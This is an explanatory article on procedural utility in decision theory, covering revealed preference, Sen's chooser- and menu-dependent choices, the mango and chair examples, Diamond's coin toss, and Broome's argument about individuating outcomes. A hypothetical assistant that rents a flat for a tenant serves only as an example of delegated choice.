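# Procedural Utility and the Value of Outcomes That Depend on Who Chose

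## Choices, outcomes and preferences in standard theory

Procedural utility is the well-being or value that people get from how a result comes about, including who chose it, rather than from the result itself. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have asked whether people value a result more, or less, for having chosen it themselves, whether it makes sense to do so, and how to measure the difference. In much of this work, they start from the standard economic theory of choice or argue against it.

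A tenant reads listings for flats on Mill Street, Park Road and Station Road, and rents the one on Mill Street for 900 euros a month. Suppose instead that an assistant reads the same listings and rents the same flat for her on the same terms. Is she equally well off in both cases?

A standard economist would first look for ordinary differences. Using the assistant saved the tenant an evening of reading, but she may also have paid a fee or spent a nervous week wondering which flat she would end up in. An economist can count all of these along with the rent. If they cancel out, the usual answer is that nothing of value differs, because she has the same flat for the same money and therefore the same utility. Part of that answer comes from the theory of choice and part from habit, and we need a few terms to tell them apart.

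### Preference, indifference and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to a particular person, and comparative because it involves at least two options. Calling a flat good is an evaluation but not a preference, because it doesn't compare the flat with another.

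Rubinstein's graduate textbook *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory* (2012) describes a person's preferences as answers to a long questionnaire. For every pair of things x and y, the respondent must tick exactly one of three boxes: I prefer x to y (x ≻ y), I prefer y to x (y ≻ x), or I am indifferent (x ~ y). The rules forbid replies such as "I love x and I hate y", which brings in strength of feeling, and "It depends on the circumstances". A tenant who wrote "it depends on who picks it" next to Mill Street would be breaking the same rule. She could express this within the rules only if the questionnaire listed "Mill Street, picked by me" and "Mill Street, picked by the assistant" as separate items, and the rules do not determine whether it should.

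The answers must also be consistent. They must not depend on which of the two things the question names first, and they must be transitive, meaning that someone who prefers x to y and y to z must prefer x to z. The best-known argument for transitivity, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, is that a trader could keep taking money from anyone whose preferences were not transitive. Suppose the tenant prefers Mill Street to Park Road, Park Road to Station Road, and Station Road to Mill Street, and would pay 10 euros for each improvement. Starting in Mill Street, she pays to move to Station Road, again to move to Park Road, and a third time to return to Mill Street, so she has spent 30 euros to end up in the flat she started with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument works only if she will always pay something for the next improvement, however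 much she has already spent.

Indifference differs from having no opinion. A tenant who is indifferent between Park Road and Station Road has compared them and concluded that they would be equally content with either.

A utility function u expresses such a ranking by assigning each option a number so that u(x) > u(y) exactly when x ≻ y. If the tenant ranks Mill Street first, Park Road second and Station Road third, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 will do, and so will 100, 7 and 2, because only their order matters. Earlier economists largely took utility to be an amount of pleasure and used it to explain preferences. Around the turn of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure that amount and that social scientists should make do with rankings. Economists then came to treat preference as the basic notion and utility as a summary of it. So an economist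 who says that the tenant has "the same utility" in both cases means that she would be indifferent between them and is not describing her feelings.

### Reading preferences off choices

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. If the tenant takes Mill Street when she could have had Park Road, she has revealed that Mill Street is at least as good to her. Most economists kept the mental notion of preference but still use the technique of revealed preference. They use it to infer a person's ranking from her choices and to check whether those choices are consistent enough to come from any ranking.

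For that check, economists need to look at several menus, which are the sets of options from which someone chooses. C(S) denotes the option the tenant would take from menu S, or the options if she would be content with any of several. Economists then test whether C meets two conditions.

The first is contraction consistency, also known as Property alpha, the name that the economist Amartya Sen gave it. If the tenant takes an option from a large menu, she must also take it from any smaller menu that contains it. In symbols, where T is the large menu and S the small one:

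If x ∈ S ⊆ T and x ∈ C(T), then x ∈ C(S).

In the lecture slides *Choice Functions and Revealed Preference*, Gray explains in everyday terms that taking away other options cannot turn a winner into a loser.

The other is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If the tenant takes x from a menu that also contains y, there must be no menu containing both from which she takes y and leaves x. In symbols:

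If x and y both belong to S and to T, and x ∈ C(S) and y ∈ C(T), then x ∈ C(T).

The weak axiom is in general the stronger condition, since it also governs ties. The two coincide when the tenant always takes exactly one option, as Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, note. Here is a set of choices among the three flats that obeys both:

| Menu | The tenant takes |
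|---|---|
| Mill Street, Park Road, Station Road | Mill Street |
| Mill Street, Park Road | Mill Street |
| Mill Street, Station Road | Mill Street |
| Park Road, Station Road | Park Road |

She takes Mill Street from the full menu, so Property alpha requires her to take it in the second and third rows too. It leaves the last row open because Mill Street is not on that menu, and her choice there shows which flat she ranks second. There are 24 ways to fill in the right-hand column with one flat per row, but only six obey Property alpha, one for each way of ranking three flats. This is a small case of a general result. Rubinstein and Salant state that when a person chooses from every menu that can be formed from a finite set of options, the choices fit some preference ranking if and only if they obey the weak axiom.

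Gray illustrates a breach with a customer who hears that a shop has veggie, chicken and lamb shawarma and orders the chicken. When he learns that there is no lamb, he switches to the veggie. No ranking of the three fillings can produce both choices, because the first requires chicken to rank above veggie and the second requires the reverse.

Property alpha rests on the idea that an agent's desires are in place before she chooses. Rubinstein describes rational choice as a sequence in which the agent asks what is desirable, then what is feasible, and then chooses the most desirable feasible option. Because her desires are in place before she looks at the menu, they cannot depend on what is on it. Sen, however, has defended some choices that violate Property alpha. He distinguishes the end result alone (the culmination outcome) from the result together with the process that led to it (the comprehensive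 outcome).

These conditions do not specify who chooses. The function C takes a menu and returns a flat. When the assistant picks Mill Street, an observer learns something about the assistant, but not whether the tenant minds having the choice made for her. To reveal that, she would have to choose from another menu, with the options "choose for myself" and "let the assistant choose".

Even then the observer has to describe the options as she sees them. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who receives the files of two candidates, A and B, piled in alphabetical order. He ignores what is in the files and picks A because he prefers whichever is on top. An observer might conclude that he prefers candidate A. His behaviour is orderly, but the observer has misread what he was choosing between. Rubinstein and Salant conclude that economists cannot avoid assumptions about how people perceive their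 options, especially when they want to judge how well off people are as well as describe what they do. An economist could make the same mistake by describing an option as "a flat" when the tenant sees it as "a flat I found".

### The habit of valuing only end results

The conditions on preference and choice do not specify what people's preferences are about. Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003), in *Introducing Procedural Utility*, point out that economists have been deliberately vague on this since the 1930s, when they stopped trying to observe utility directly and began to infer it from behaviour. People could in principle value anything, including how a decision came about, but economists who use expected utility theory or game theory generally write down preferences over monetary payoffs. Their models cover what a person ends up with and what it cost her.

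The conclusion that the tenant is equally well off in both cases therefore comes from a convention about what to put on the list. If the list treats "Mill Street, picked by me" and "Mill Street, picked by the assistant" as two items, a tenant can rank the first above the second and still have transitive preferences, and her choices can satisfy Property alpha and the weak axiom.

Even Frey and colleagues credit the focus on outcomes with much of the success of economics. Rents and floor plans are easy to observe and compare, but the meaning a process has for someone is not. A theorist who can put anything into the description of an outcome can also explain any choice after the fact, which is a good reason to keep descriptions short. But if people do care who chose, a model built on end results cannot represent this, and the economist will attribute their behaviour to error or some other motive.

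### What a choice is worth

Economists usually measure the value of choosing in money. Willingness to pay is the most that a person would give up to get something. A tenant who would pay 30 euros a month for a parking space, but not 31, has a willingness to pay of 30 euros a month. The amount can be negative. Someone who would accept a thing only if they were also paid at least 20 euros has a willingness to pay of minus 20 euros.

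Many choices have uncertain results, and for these economists use the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that a person finds exactly as good as a gamble. Here the utility numbers must carry more than an order, because the theory weights each one by its probability and adds them up. For a gamble that pays x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the certainty equivalent CE satisfies

u(CE) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

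If a person's utility is the square root of the money she receives, an even chance of 100 euros or nothing has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Her certainty equivalent is 25 euros, since the square root of 25 is also 5. The gamble pays 50 euros on average, so she would give up up to half of that to avoid the risk. The reference entry *Certainty Equivalent* also describes this amount as the least she would accept for selling the gamble.

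The tenant's decision whether to use the assistant is a choice between two gambles of this kind, since she does not know beforehand which flat either search will turn up. Its value to her has two parts. The instrumental value of choosing is the value that comes from getting a better result. If her own search is worth a sure 70 euros to her and the assistant's search a sure 60, choosing for herself has an instrumental value of 10 euros. The intrinsic value of choosing is whatever value is left once the effect on the result is gone. If she would pay 15 euros to be the one who picks even when the result is certain to be just as good either way, the intrinsic value is 15 euros, and if she would pay 15 euros to be spared the decision, it is minus 15. As a simple piece of bookkeeping, which is close enough for small sums:

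willingness to pay to choose = instrumental value + intrinsic value

With the figures above, she would pay up to 10 + 15 = 25 euros to keep the choice. According to *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2023), the dominant view in economics includes only the first term, because it holds that people value choosing for letting them get what they like best.

An outsider can see the 25 euros but not how it splits into 10 and 15. Suppose two more tenants would each pay exactly 25 euros to choose a flat themselves rather than leave the choice to the assistant. One trusts the assistant to choose as well as she would, but wants to pick her own home. The other does not care who picks, but thinks there is an even chance that the assistant will pick a flat worth 50 euros less to her. The first tenant pays only for the intrinsic value of choosing and the second only for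 its instrumental value, yet they behave identically. The second tenant's payment is instrumental even if she underrates the assistant, because she is still paying for a better flat, even though she will not get one.

The value of choosing is hard to measure mainly because people who keep a choice usually also get a better result, or at least expect one. They usually know their own tastes better than a delegate does (the person, random device or AI system that would choose for them). Asking people directly does not remove the problem, because a tenant who says it is very important to her to decide for herself may be thinking of the flats she would otherwise get. Freundt and colleagues judge that in most circumstances neither survey answers nor observed behaviour can separate the value of choosing from the value of the expected result, since tastes and beliefs differ so much from person to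 person. They are also wary of studies that attribute whatever other explanations cannot account for, such as some pay differences in self-employment, to a taste for autonomy. Those differences could as easily come from something the researchers measured badly or left out.

Choosing a flat herself has no instrumental value to the tenant if she is indifferent between all the options. If Park Road and Station Road are equally good to her, neither the assistant's competence nor her opinion of it can affect how good her result will be. It is not enough that she and the assistant would have picked the same flat, because she does not know this when she decides whether to hand over the choice, and she may pay to avoid a mistake that the assistant was never going to make. When the flats are equally good to her, an economist who counts only end results must predict that she would pay nothing to choose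 between them or to avoid choosing. Any other amount is the intrinsic value of choosing, positive or negative, and experimenters have since found that many people do pay to decide.

The test works only if the tenant is really indifferent between the flats. If she in fact values Park Road at 2 euros more than Station Road, she has an ordinary reason to pay to keep the choice, but only up to 2 euros, even if she is sure that the assistant would pick the wrong flat. A payment of 15 euros would need another explanation.

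## Chooser dependence and menu dependence

The intrinsic value of choosing can also be negative, as in two examples from the economist Amartya Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). In the first, a guest arrives at a garden party and spots the most comfortable chair. She would be delighted if the host told her to sit in it, but she won't rush to take it herself. Left to choose, she sits somewhere less comfortable. In the second, someone who prefers mangoes to apples refuses to pick the last mango from a fruit basket, but is very pleased when somebody else forces it on her.

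In both examples the person is happier when someone else chooses. The tenant who would pay 15 euros to pick her own flat has the opposite preference. A model that considers only end results can represent neither preference.

### The chair and the mango

The culmination outcome of the garden party is who sits in which chair, while the comprehensive outcome also includes how they came to sit there, in particular who chose. A guest whom the host puts in the best chair has the same culmination outcome as a guest who got to it first, but a different comprehensive outcome. Sen argues that a guest who takes the worse chair may still be maximizing, because she ranks comprehensive outcomes. She may rank "best chair, assigned by the host" highest, but she can't pick that outcome herself.

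Suppose the best chair is worth 10 to her in comfort and an ordinary one 6, but taking the best chair herself would reduce its value to her by 7, for reasons we can leave open for now. The best chair is then worth 10 if the host gives it to her but only 3 if she takes it, so when the choice is hers, she picks an ordinary chair. She would give up as much as 4 to have the host decide, if she were sure the host would give her the best one.

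An observer who doesn't know that the guest loses 7 by choosing the best chair herself will conclude that she finds the ordinary chair more comfortable. The observer can't see this loss directly, because the guest never takes the best chair. The intrinsic value of choosing is minus 7 when the result is held fixed at the best chair, and zero when it is held fixed at an ordinary chair, since nobody minds a guest picking one of those. So even for one person on one afternoon, the value of being the chooser can depend on what she ends up with.

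Sen contrasts such people's choices with maximization in physics. Light takes the quickest path between two points without choosing it, so a theory of light has no act of choice to leave out. Economists adopted much of the mathematics, along with the habit of ignoring the act of choice.

### Adding the chooser and the menu to the preference

Sen attaches the circumstances of a choice to the preference and leaves the options as they are. He could instead have put the process into the description of each option, so that "mango" became "mango taken by me from a basket with no other mango". He gives person i's preference relation two further labels, j for whoever is choosing and S for the menu. Written on one line, x Rᵢ(j, S) y means that i finds x at least as good as y when j chooses from S, and x Pᵢ(j, S) y means that i then strictly prefers x to y. Standard theory omits both labels because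 it assumes the chooser and the menu make no difference to i's preferences.

Suppose that basket S holds one mango, m₁, and two apples, a₁ and a₂. The larger basket T holds the same fruit and a second mango, m₂. The fruit lover's preferences are:

m₁ Pᵢ(j, S) a₁ (mango over apple if someone else chooses from S)

a₁ Pᵢ(i, S) m₁ (apple over mango if she chooses from S)

m₁ Pᵢ(i, T) a₁ (mango over apple if she chooses from T)

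The first two lines differ only in who chooses, and her preference between the same two fruits changes with the chooser, which is chooser dependence. The last two lines show menu dependence, because her preference changes when only the contents of the basket differ. The two effects interact, because she objects to the last mango being taken only when she is the one taking it. The table omits the case where someone else chooses from T, but she would presumably want a mango then as well.

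| Who chooses | From S (one mango, two apples) | From T (two mangoes, two apples) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else | She hopes for a mango | She hopes for a mango |
| She herself | She takes an apple | She takes a mango |

Her own choices, in the bottom row, break both standard consistency conditions. If she is indifferent between fruits of the same kind, then C(S) = {a₁, a₂} and C(T) = {m₁, m₂}. Mango m₁ is in C(T) and in S, which is a subset of T, so Property alpha requires it to be in C(S), but it isn't.

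She breaks the weak axiom too. Both baskets contain a₁ and m₁, and she takes a₁ from S when she could have had m₁. The axiom then allows her to take m₁ from T only if a₁ is also in C(T), but C(T) contains no apples.

The top row is irrelevant to both arguments, because when someone else hands her a mango she has taken nothing. Chooser dependence on its own therefore violates neither condition. An economist could watch the garden-party guest choose from every possible set of ordinary chairs and one good one, find her choices consistent, and never learn that she would have been glad to be given the good one.

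The three lines also don't show that Sen's fruit lover would rather not choose, because each line compares two fruits with the chooser held fixed. For that we need her ranking of comprehensive outcomes. She puts "mango, given to me" above "apple, picked by me", and puts "mango, picked by me" last. Somebody else could agree with all three lines and still prefer picking an apple to being given a mango, perhaps because he dislikes having people press food on him. The tenant from Mill Street also cares about comprehensive outcomes, since she would pay to be the one who picks. But unlike the other two, she ranks the results in the same order whoever picks, so her preference between flats is not chooser-dependent.

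### Why the chooser might matter

Sen gives four explanations for why the guest doesn't take the good chair, and he accepts that several may be true at once. In the numerical example, they are four accounts of what makes up the 7.

One explanation is reputation. She may expect to do better in future if people think of her as a considerate guest and not as someone who grabs chairs. End results are still her only ultimate concern. She gives up some comfort today for invitations later, and an economist can add those invitations to the list of results without mentioning the process. On this explanation, her reluctance has nothing to do with the intrinsic value of choosing, and it should vanish at a party where nobody knows her or will see her again.

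She may instead think it morally wrong to take the best chair when others would like it too, whether or not anyone is watching. She then cares about what she does as well as who ends up in which chair. Putting a number on her reluctance is also questionable. A penalty of 7 implies that she would take a chair worth 14, but someone with a firm moral commitment might not take it however comfortable it was.

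The process may also affect her well-being directly. She may not enjoy the looks she gets as she heads for the chair, even if nobody remembers them the next day. This is still self-interest, but her interests now include how she came to be sitting there, so her utility can't depend only on which chair she gets. Of the four, this is the closest to procedural utility in the sense of well-being.

Finally, she may just be following a convention. Guests don't rush for the best chair, and she behaves as guests do without calculating her advantage or consulting her conscience. A theorist may be able to explain why the convention survives by pointing to its results, for example that parties go better where people observe it, but the guest need not have those results in mind.

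Jullien (2013) writes in *Intentional apple-choice behaviors* that Sen thinks economists can already model reputation, and can model direct effects on well-being if they widen the utility function. Evolutionary game theory, which studies how patterns of behaviour spread and persist, can deal with convention. Existing models leave out moral commitment and mixtures of all four.

Jullien also invents a dinner-party example in which it matters who the other chooser is. A guest, Mike, won't take the last apple from a plate. He accepts it when the host hands it to him. When the drunkest person in the room hands it to him, shouting "to hell with good manners", he is ashamed and declines. In all three situations his menu is the last apple or nothing. A model therefore needs to distinguish between different other choosers, as well as between "I chose" and "someone else chose". Sen's notation allows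 this, because j can stand for any particular person and the preference may differ for each.

Voting illustrates a preference for taking part in a choice. In a large election a single vote almost never changes the result, so a person who cared only about who won would have little reason to vote. In Sen's terms, "my candidate won and I voted" and "my candidate won and I stayed at home" have the same culmination outcome but are different comprehensive outcomes. Someone who values taking part can prefer the first and vote for that reason. This explanation would have more support if the same voter objected to an official casting an identical ballot on her behalf.

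Sen answers the objection that his examples are merely cases of framing by pointing out that the decision itself varies in them. There is a second mango in the basket, or someone else is choosing, and no rewording could turn one situation into the other. In framing, people decide differently because the same problem is worded differently. For instance, patients are readier to accept an operation when told it has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told it has a 10 per cent death rate. Most theorists regard such reversals as mistakes, since the operation is the same. Sen is right that his examples differ from this one, but he hasn't thereby shown that the guest is right to care about the difference. To judge that, we have to return to her reasons.

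### Menus as information

People sometimes reverse their choices because they learn something from the menu. In a story that Sen tells in several versions, a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to come over for tea. She chooses tea over going home, but she would go home if the acquaintance offered her a choice of tea or cocaine. This violates Property alpha, as the mango example did, because she picks going home from the larger menu but not from the smaller one.

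*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) explains her behaviour by separating the items on the menu from the consequences she cares about. "Tea" could mean tea in a house where people take cocaine or tea in a house where they don't. Suppose she values tea in a drug-free house at 10, going home at 5, and tea in the other kind of house at 0, and at first sees a one-in-ten chance that her acquaintance uses drugs. Tea is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 on average, so she accepts. Once she is offered cocaine, she is certain that her acquaintance uses drugs, so tea is worth 0 and she goes home. Her choice changes because her beliefs do, while her ranking of the consequences stays the same.

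The economists R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had used a similar example in 1957, which *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) retells. A diner offered steak or fish orders the fish. When the waiter adds that there are also frog's legs and fried snails, the diner switches to steak, because he has found that only good restaurants serve those dishes and he trusts only a good restaurant to cook steak. The shawarma customer in the previous section looked foolish when he switched from chicken to veggie on hearing that there was no lamb, but he might have had a similar reason if he thought that a shop without lamb was unlikely to prepare meat well.

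Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish these cases from the last mango. The diner wants a good steak, which we can define without mentioning the menu. The menu only gives him evidence about the cooking, so they call this menu-dependent information. The fruit lover wants not to take the last fruit of its kind, and which fruit that is depends on what else is in the basket. They call this menu-dependent criteria. More knowledge would end the first kind of reversal, since the snails wouldn't affect the diner's choice if he already knew how good the kitchen was. It wouldn't end the second, because the fruit lover already knows everything about the mango.

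A change of chooser can carry information too. When the host hands the guest the last mango, the guest learns that the host doesn't mind her having it, and perhaps that nobody else wants it. If this information is the only reason she is pleased, she should be just as willing to take the mango herself once the host has asked everyone to finish the fruit. If she still hesitates, she minds being the one who takes it.

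Other options can also change what an act counts as. In an example of Sen's that Jullien reports, someone who eats nothing when he could have eaten well is fasting, but if his only alternative was to go half hungry, there is less point in refusing. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) write in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that the menu determines what a choice means as well as which choices are physically possible. The people in these examples rank the options on a menu in light of the other options there, whereas people with a preference for flexibility rank the menus themselves and value a longer one for keeping their options open.

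Sen drew a general conclusion from such reversals in an earlier paper, *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). He argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Bhattacharyya and colleagues defend this claim. They point out that when choices violate Property alpha, an observer learns only that the person is incoherent, that the observer's description of her options leaves out something she cares about, or both. The choices alone can't settle which, and since people may have any number of concerns, no observer can be certain of having included them all.

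### What the theorems establish

Sen also asks how much an observer can infer about a person's preferences from the pattern of her choices. A preference is menu-independent if the person ranks any two options the same way whatever else is available. A choice function is binary if a single set of pairwise comparisons generates it, so that from every menu she chooses the options that are at least as good as each of the others. Binariness is a weaker condition than fitting a full ranking. Baccelli and Mongin call it even more basic than transitivity, because a relation between pairs of options has to exist before it can be transitive.

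Someone who always takes the best option by a menu-independent preference makes binary choices. Binary choices satisfy Property alpha, because if m₁ is at least as good as everything in T, it is at least as good as everything in S, which is part of T. They also satisfy a companion condition, that if she would take an option from each of two menus, she would also take it from the two combined. An older theorem of Sen's shows the converse, that choices satisfying both conditions are binary when we know what the person would take from every menu that can be formed from a finite set of options. The fruit lover breaks Property alpha, so no fixed set of comparisons between mangoes and apples can generate her choices.

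Sen proves that menu-independent preferences lead to menu-independent choices, but that menu-independent choices can also come from preferences that depend on the menu. Suppose that when all three flats are free, the tenant ranks Mill Street first, Park Road second and Station Road third, but once someone else has taken Mill Street, she ranks Station Road above Park Road. She takes Mill Street whenever it is available, and Station Road when it is not. Her choices fit the fixed ranking Mill Street, Station Road, Park Road, so anyone watching would credit her with it. They would not see that she prefers Park Road to Station Road when all three are free, because she then takes Mill Street.

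If a person who takes the best available option violates Property alpha, she has no menu-independent preference over the options as the observer has described them, but she may lack one even if she never violates it.

Sen's other reason for studying the act of choice is that people often have to choose before they have made up their minds. He therefore distinguishes optimizing from maximizing. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option on the menu, and maximal if no other option on the menu is better. The two differ when a person cannot compare some of her options. In the old story, Buridan's ass stands between two haystacks, cannot decide which is better, and starves. If the ass cannot compare the haystacks, neither is optimal, since neither is at least as good as the other. Both are maximal, because no available option is better than either. A maximizing ass would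 eat from either haystack, since starving is worse than both.

An observer cannot tell this ass from an indifferent one, since both will eat from either haystack. In general, if we treat every pair of options that a person cannot compare as a tie, the optimal options are exactly those that were maximal before. According to Jullien, Sen also shows that someone whose preferences depend on the menu may be able to maximize where she cannot optimize.

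So a theorist can keep the idea that people maximize and let their ranking vary with the menu. But without some limit on how the ranking may vary, the theory fits any behaviour, because for each menu we can invent a ranking with the chosen option on top. The theory makes predictions only when someone specifies what the variation depends on, such as whether a mango is the last one, and has a reason for this other than the choices the theory is meant to explain.

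### Rules about what one may take

The fruit lover might instead say that she always prefers mangoes to apples but has a rule against taking the last of anything. Sen models such rules as constraints that people impose on themselves. Each menu S has a permissible subset K(S), the options her rule allows, and she takes the one she likes best from that subset. From the small basket she may take only an apple, so K(S) = {a₁, a₂}, and she takes an apple. From the large one she may take anything, so K(T) = T, and she takes a mango. The permissible subset changes with the basket, but her ranking of the fruit stays the same.

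Sen proves that a theorist can always convert such a rule into a preference. For each menu, the theorist keeps the person's ranking of the permissible options and moves the forbidden ones below all of them. The best option in the new ranking is the best permissible option in the old one, so both descriptions predict the same choices. But the new ranking generally has to vary with the menu. For example, it puts m₁ below the apples in S and above them in T.

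The two descriptions fit the same choices but attribute different things to her. If the concern is part of her preference, she prefers the apple when she faces the small basket. If it is a rule, she wants the mango but won't take it, which is probably closer to what she would tell us. The rule also easily explains why she is pleased when somebody forces the mango on her. She liked mangoes all along, and the rule restricts only what she may take, not what others may give her. To get the same result from preferences alone, we need the label j and a separate ranking for when someone else chooses.

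Bossert and Suzumura turn this idea into a test of consistency. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that the norm forbids choosing from that menu. If someone picks an apple when the norm ruled out the only mango, an observer cannot infer from her choice how she ranks apples and mangoes. The observer should infer a preference for one thing over another only when both were permissible, and then check whether the inferred preferences are consistent. The fruit lover would still fail this test if she took only apples from a basket with two of each fruit and only mangoes from a basket with three of each, because the rule about last fruits forbids nothing in either basket. If a norm never forbids anything, the test is the same as the ordinary test of consistency.

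In their view, this makes Sen's criticism compatible with the standard theory. Bhattacharyya and colleagues disagree, because a theorist has to know which norms a person observes before drawing up the list, which was Sen's original point. They also object that a list of forbidden options leaves no room for trade-offs. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't had one for five years may take the last one in spite of the rule, although he would never take the last pear. He weighs the rule against his desire for the fruit, so the rule is better described as part of his preferences than as a prohibition. A prohibition better describes a guest who would leave the chair alone however comfortable it was. Which description fits depends on the person and the case, and an observer who never sees the temptation vary cannot tell which one applies.

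Some critics think there was never any inconsistency to explain. In *Choosing and Describing*, Neumann (2007) considers a person who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. She takes the small slice when offered a small and a medium one, but the medium slice when a large one is added. This violates Property alpha if we identify the slices by their size. Neumann holds that such examples depend on descriptions that omit features crucial to the choice. If we describe what she takes as "the second-largest slice", she takes the same thing both times, and he concludes that all of Sen's inconsistencies disappear under adequate descriptions. Sen's objection to this kind of relabelling is that consistency conditions have nothing left to test if no option ever appears on more than one menu.

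## When the same result counts as a different outcome

Neumann repaired the cake example by renaming the slices, and the same repair works for fruit. Let S be the basket with one mango and T the basket with two. If "mango, picked by me from S" and "mango, picked by me from T" are different outcomes, the fruit lover can refuse the first and take the second without contradicting herself. Apples are renamed in the same way, as in "apple, picked by me from S".

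This repair would make any pattern of choices consistent. There were 24 ways for the tenant to pick one flat from each of her four menus, and only six of them obeyed Property alpha. If every flat carries the name of the menu it came from, all 24 do. Property alpha applies only where one menu is part of another, and after the relabelling no two menus share an option. The weak axiom can't be violated either, for the same reason. This is why Sen objects to relabelling. Baccelli and Mongin quote an older version of the objection from Howard Raiffa, who wrote in 1968 of a similar repair that "no longer is zero the same as zero".

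Adding only the chooser to the label does much less damage than adding the menu. "Mill Street, picked by me" still appears on three of the tenant's four menus, and 18 of the 24 patterns still fail. Adding the chooser doesn't make the fruit lover's choices consistent, though, because she made them all herself. And a theorist who may add the chooser whenever it is convenient can attribute any refusal to delegate to a taste for picking. We need a rule of outcome individuation, which tells us whether two descriptions refer to the same outcome.

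### One treat and two children

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, gave economists a reason to doubt the simplest rule, which is to leave the process out of every outcome. In the usual telling of his example, two people have equal claims to an indivisible good, and it would be equally good for either to have it. If each result is worth 10, a coin toss is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10, the same as giving the good to one of them. Diamond still prefers the toss, because it gives the other person a fair chance.

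*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. If the only outcomes are "Abigail gets it" and "Benjamin gets it", no utilities can represent her preferences, since an average of two numbers can't be higher than both. When Abigail wins the toss, Benjamin argues that his mother should toss again, because she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. She replies that he has had his chance.

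Her reply makes sense if the outcome includes the toss. Suppose the treat is worth 10 to her if she picks the child and 12 if a fair toss does. The toss is then worth 12, and so is giving Abigail the treat once she has won. Tossing again would only undo a fair result.

The mother delegates the choice to the coin and prefers this to choosing herself, even though she would be content with either result. She may only want to avoid a quarrel, which is an ordinary concern with results. But if she would toss the coin even when the children could never find out how she decided, she cares about the process, and few people would call that unreasonable.

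### Broome's argument for rational indifference

The philosopher John Broome looked for a rule that would allow reasonable distinctions like hers and exclude the rest. In *Weighing Goods* (1991) he imagines Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. Sightseeing bores him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs Broome's argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

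1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences seem rational, although they go round in a circle.
3. The circle disappears if we split "home" in two. Maurice ranks "home, having turned down Rome" first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and "home, having turned down mountaineering" last.
4. If people may split outcomes however they like, they can remove any circle in this way, and transitivity requires nothing of them.
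5. We should therefore split an outcome only where the difference makes it rational to prefer one version to the other.
6. To apply that rule, we must hold that some preferences are irrational in themselves, however well they fit with a person's other preferences.

Broome calls a difference that passes this test a justifier. Alternatively, he lets people split outcomes freely but requires them to be indifferent between any two versions that no justifier separates. Either way, the theory needs substantive rules about what people may care about. Maurice's distinction passes if turning down the mountains really is cowardly, since that would make staying at home worse. The tenant's distinction passes if being the one who picks is a good reason to prefer a flat. If it isn't, she is rationally required to be indifferent, and she would gain nothing by paying 15 euros to pick.

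Broome argues against a view that goes back to David Hume, who saw nothing unreasonable in preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". A moderate Humean thinks we can criticize preferences for being inconsistent or for resting on a false belief, but never for their content. Broome replies that a moderate Humean can't even criticize inconsistency, because transitivity doesn't constrain preferences unless we also rule out some preferences for their content.

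Critics have disputed almost every step of the argument. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, suggests dropping the assumption that transitivity applies to every choice. It might govern how Maurice invests his savings but not how he spends his holidays. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, which Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, extends to the other axioms of expected utility theory. A travel agent could charge Maurice to exchange home for mountaineering, mountaineering for Rome, and Rome for home. But he has paid to return to where he started only if staying at home after the exchanges is the same outcome as staying at home before them. The money-pump argument therefore presupposes a rule for individuating outcomes and can't supply one. Filipović similarly argues that money pumps help only if we have already decided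 to describe outcomes as exchangeable goods.

We could also deny that Maurice is rational and tell him to decide how much he minds being a coward, then stick to it. It is harder to say anything like that to the mother.

The philosopher James Dreier denies that free splitting would make transitivity empty. Maurice ranks "home, having turned down Rome" above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to rank "home, having turned down Rome" above mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because if he stayed home when mountaineering was on offer, he would have turned down mountaineering, not Rome. But he can imagine the choice, and if he finds that he would rather go mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive.

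Filipović answers with the example of Herb, an investor who cares only about returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of strong feelings about how the companies pair up. He can have every imaginary preference that Dreier asks for and still have cyclic preferences. Dreier's test exposes people who haven't thought their distinctions through, but a silly distinction still passes if someone holds it consistently. The test is more useful for distinctions between choosers, because those comparisons can be real, as when the tenant can choose between finding herself a flat in Park Road and letting the assistant rent the one in Mill Street.

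In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, Schwarz accepts that expected utility theory is empty in Broome's sense and doesn't see this as a problem. He argues that philosophers mostly use the theory as a general account of how to pursue one's goals given one's beliefs, whatever the goals are. Any behaviour fits this account, because we can always imagine someone whose only goal is to behave in just that way. Economists want to derive laws of supply and demand, so they need a utility function over material goods. Schwarz thinks the two groups mostly talk past each other because they use the same words for different projects.

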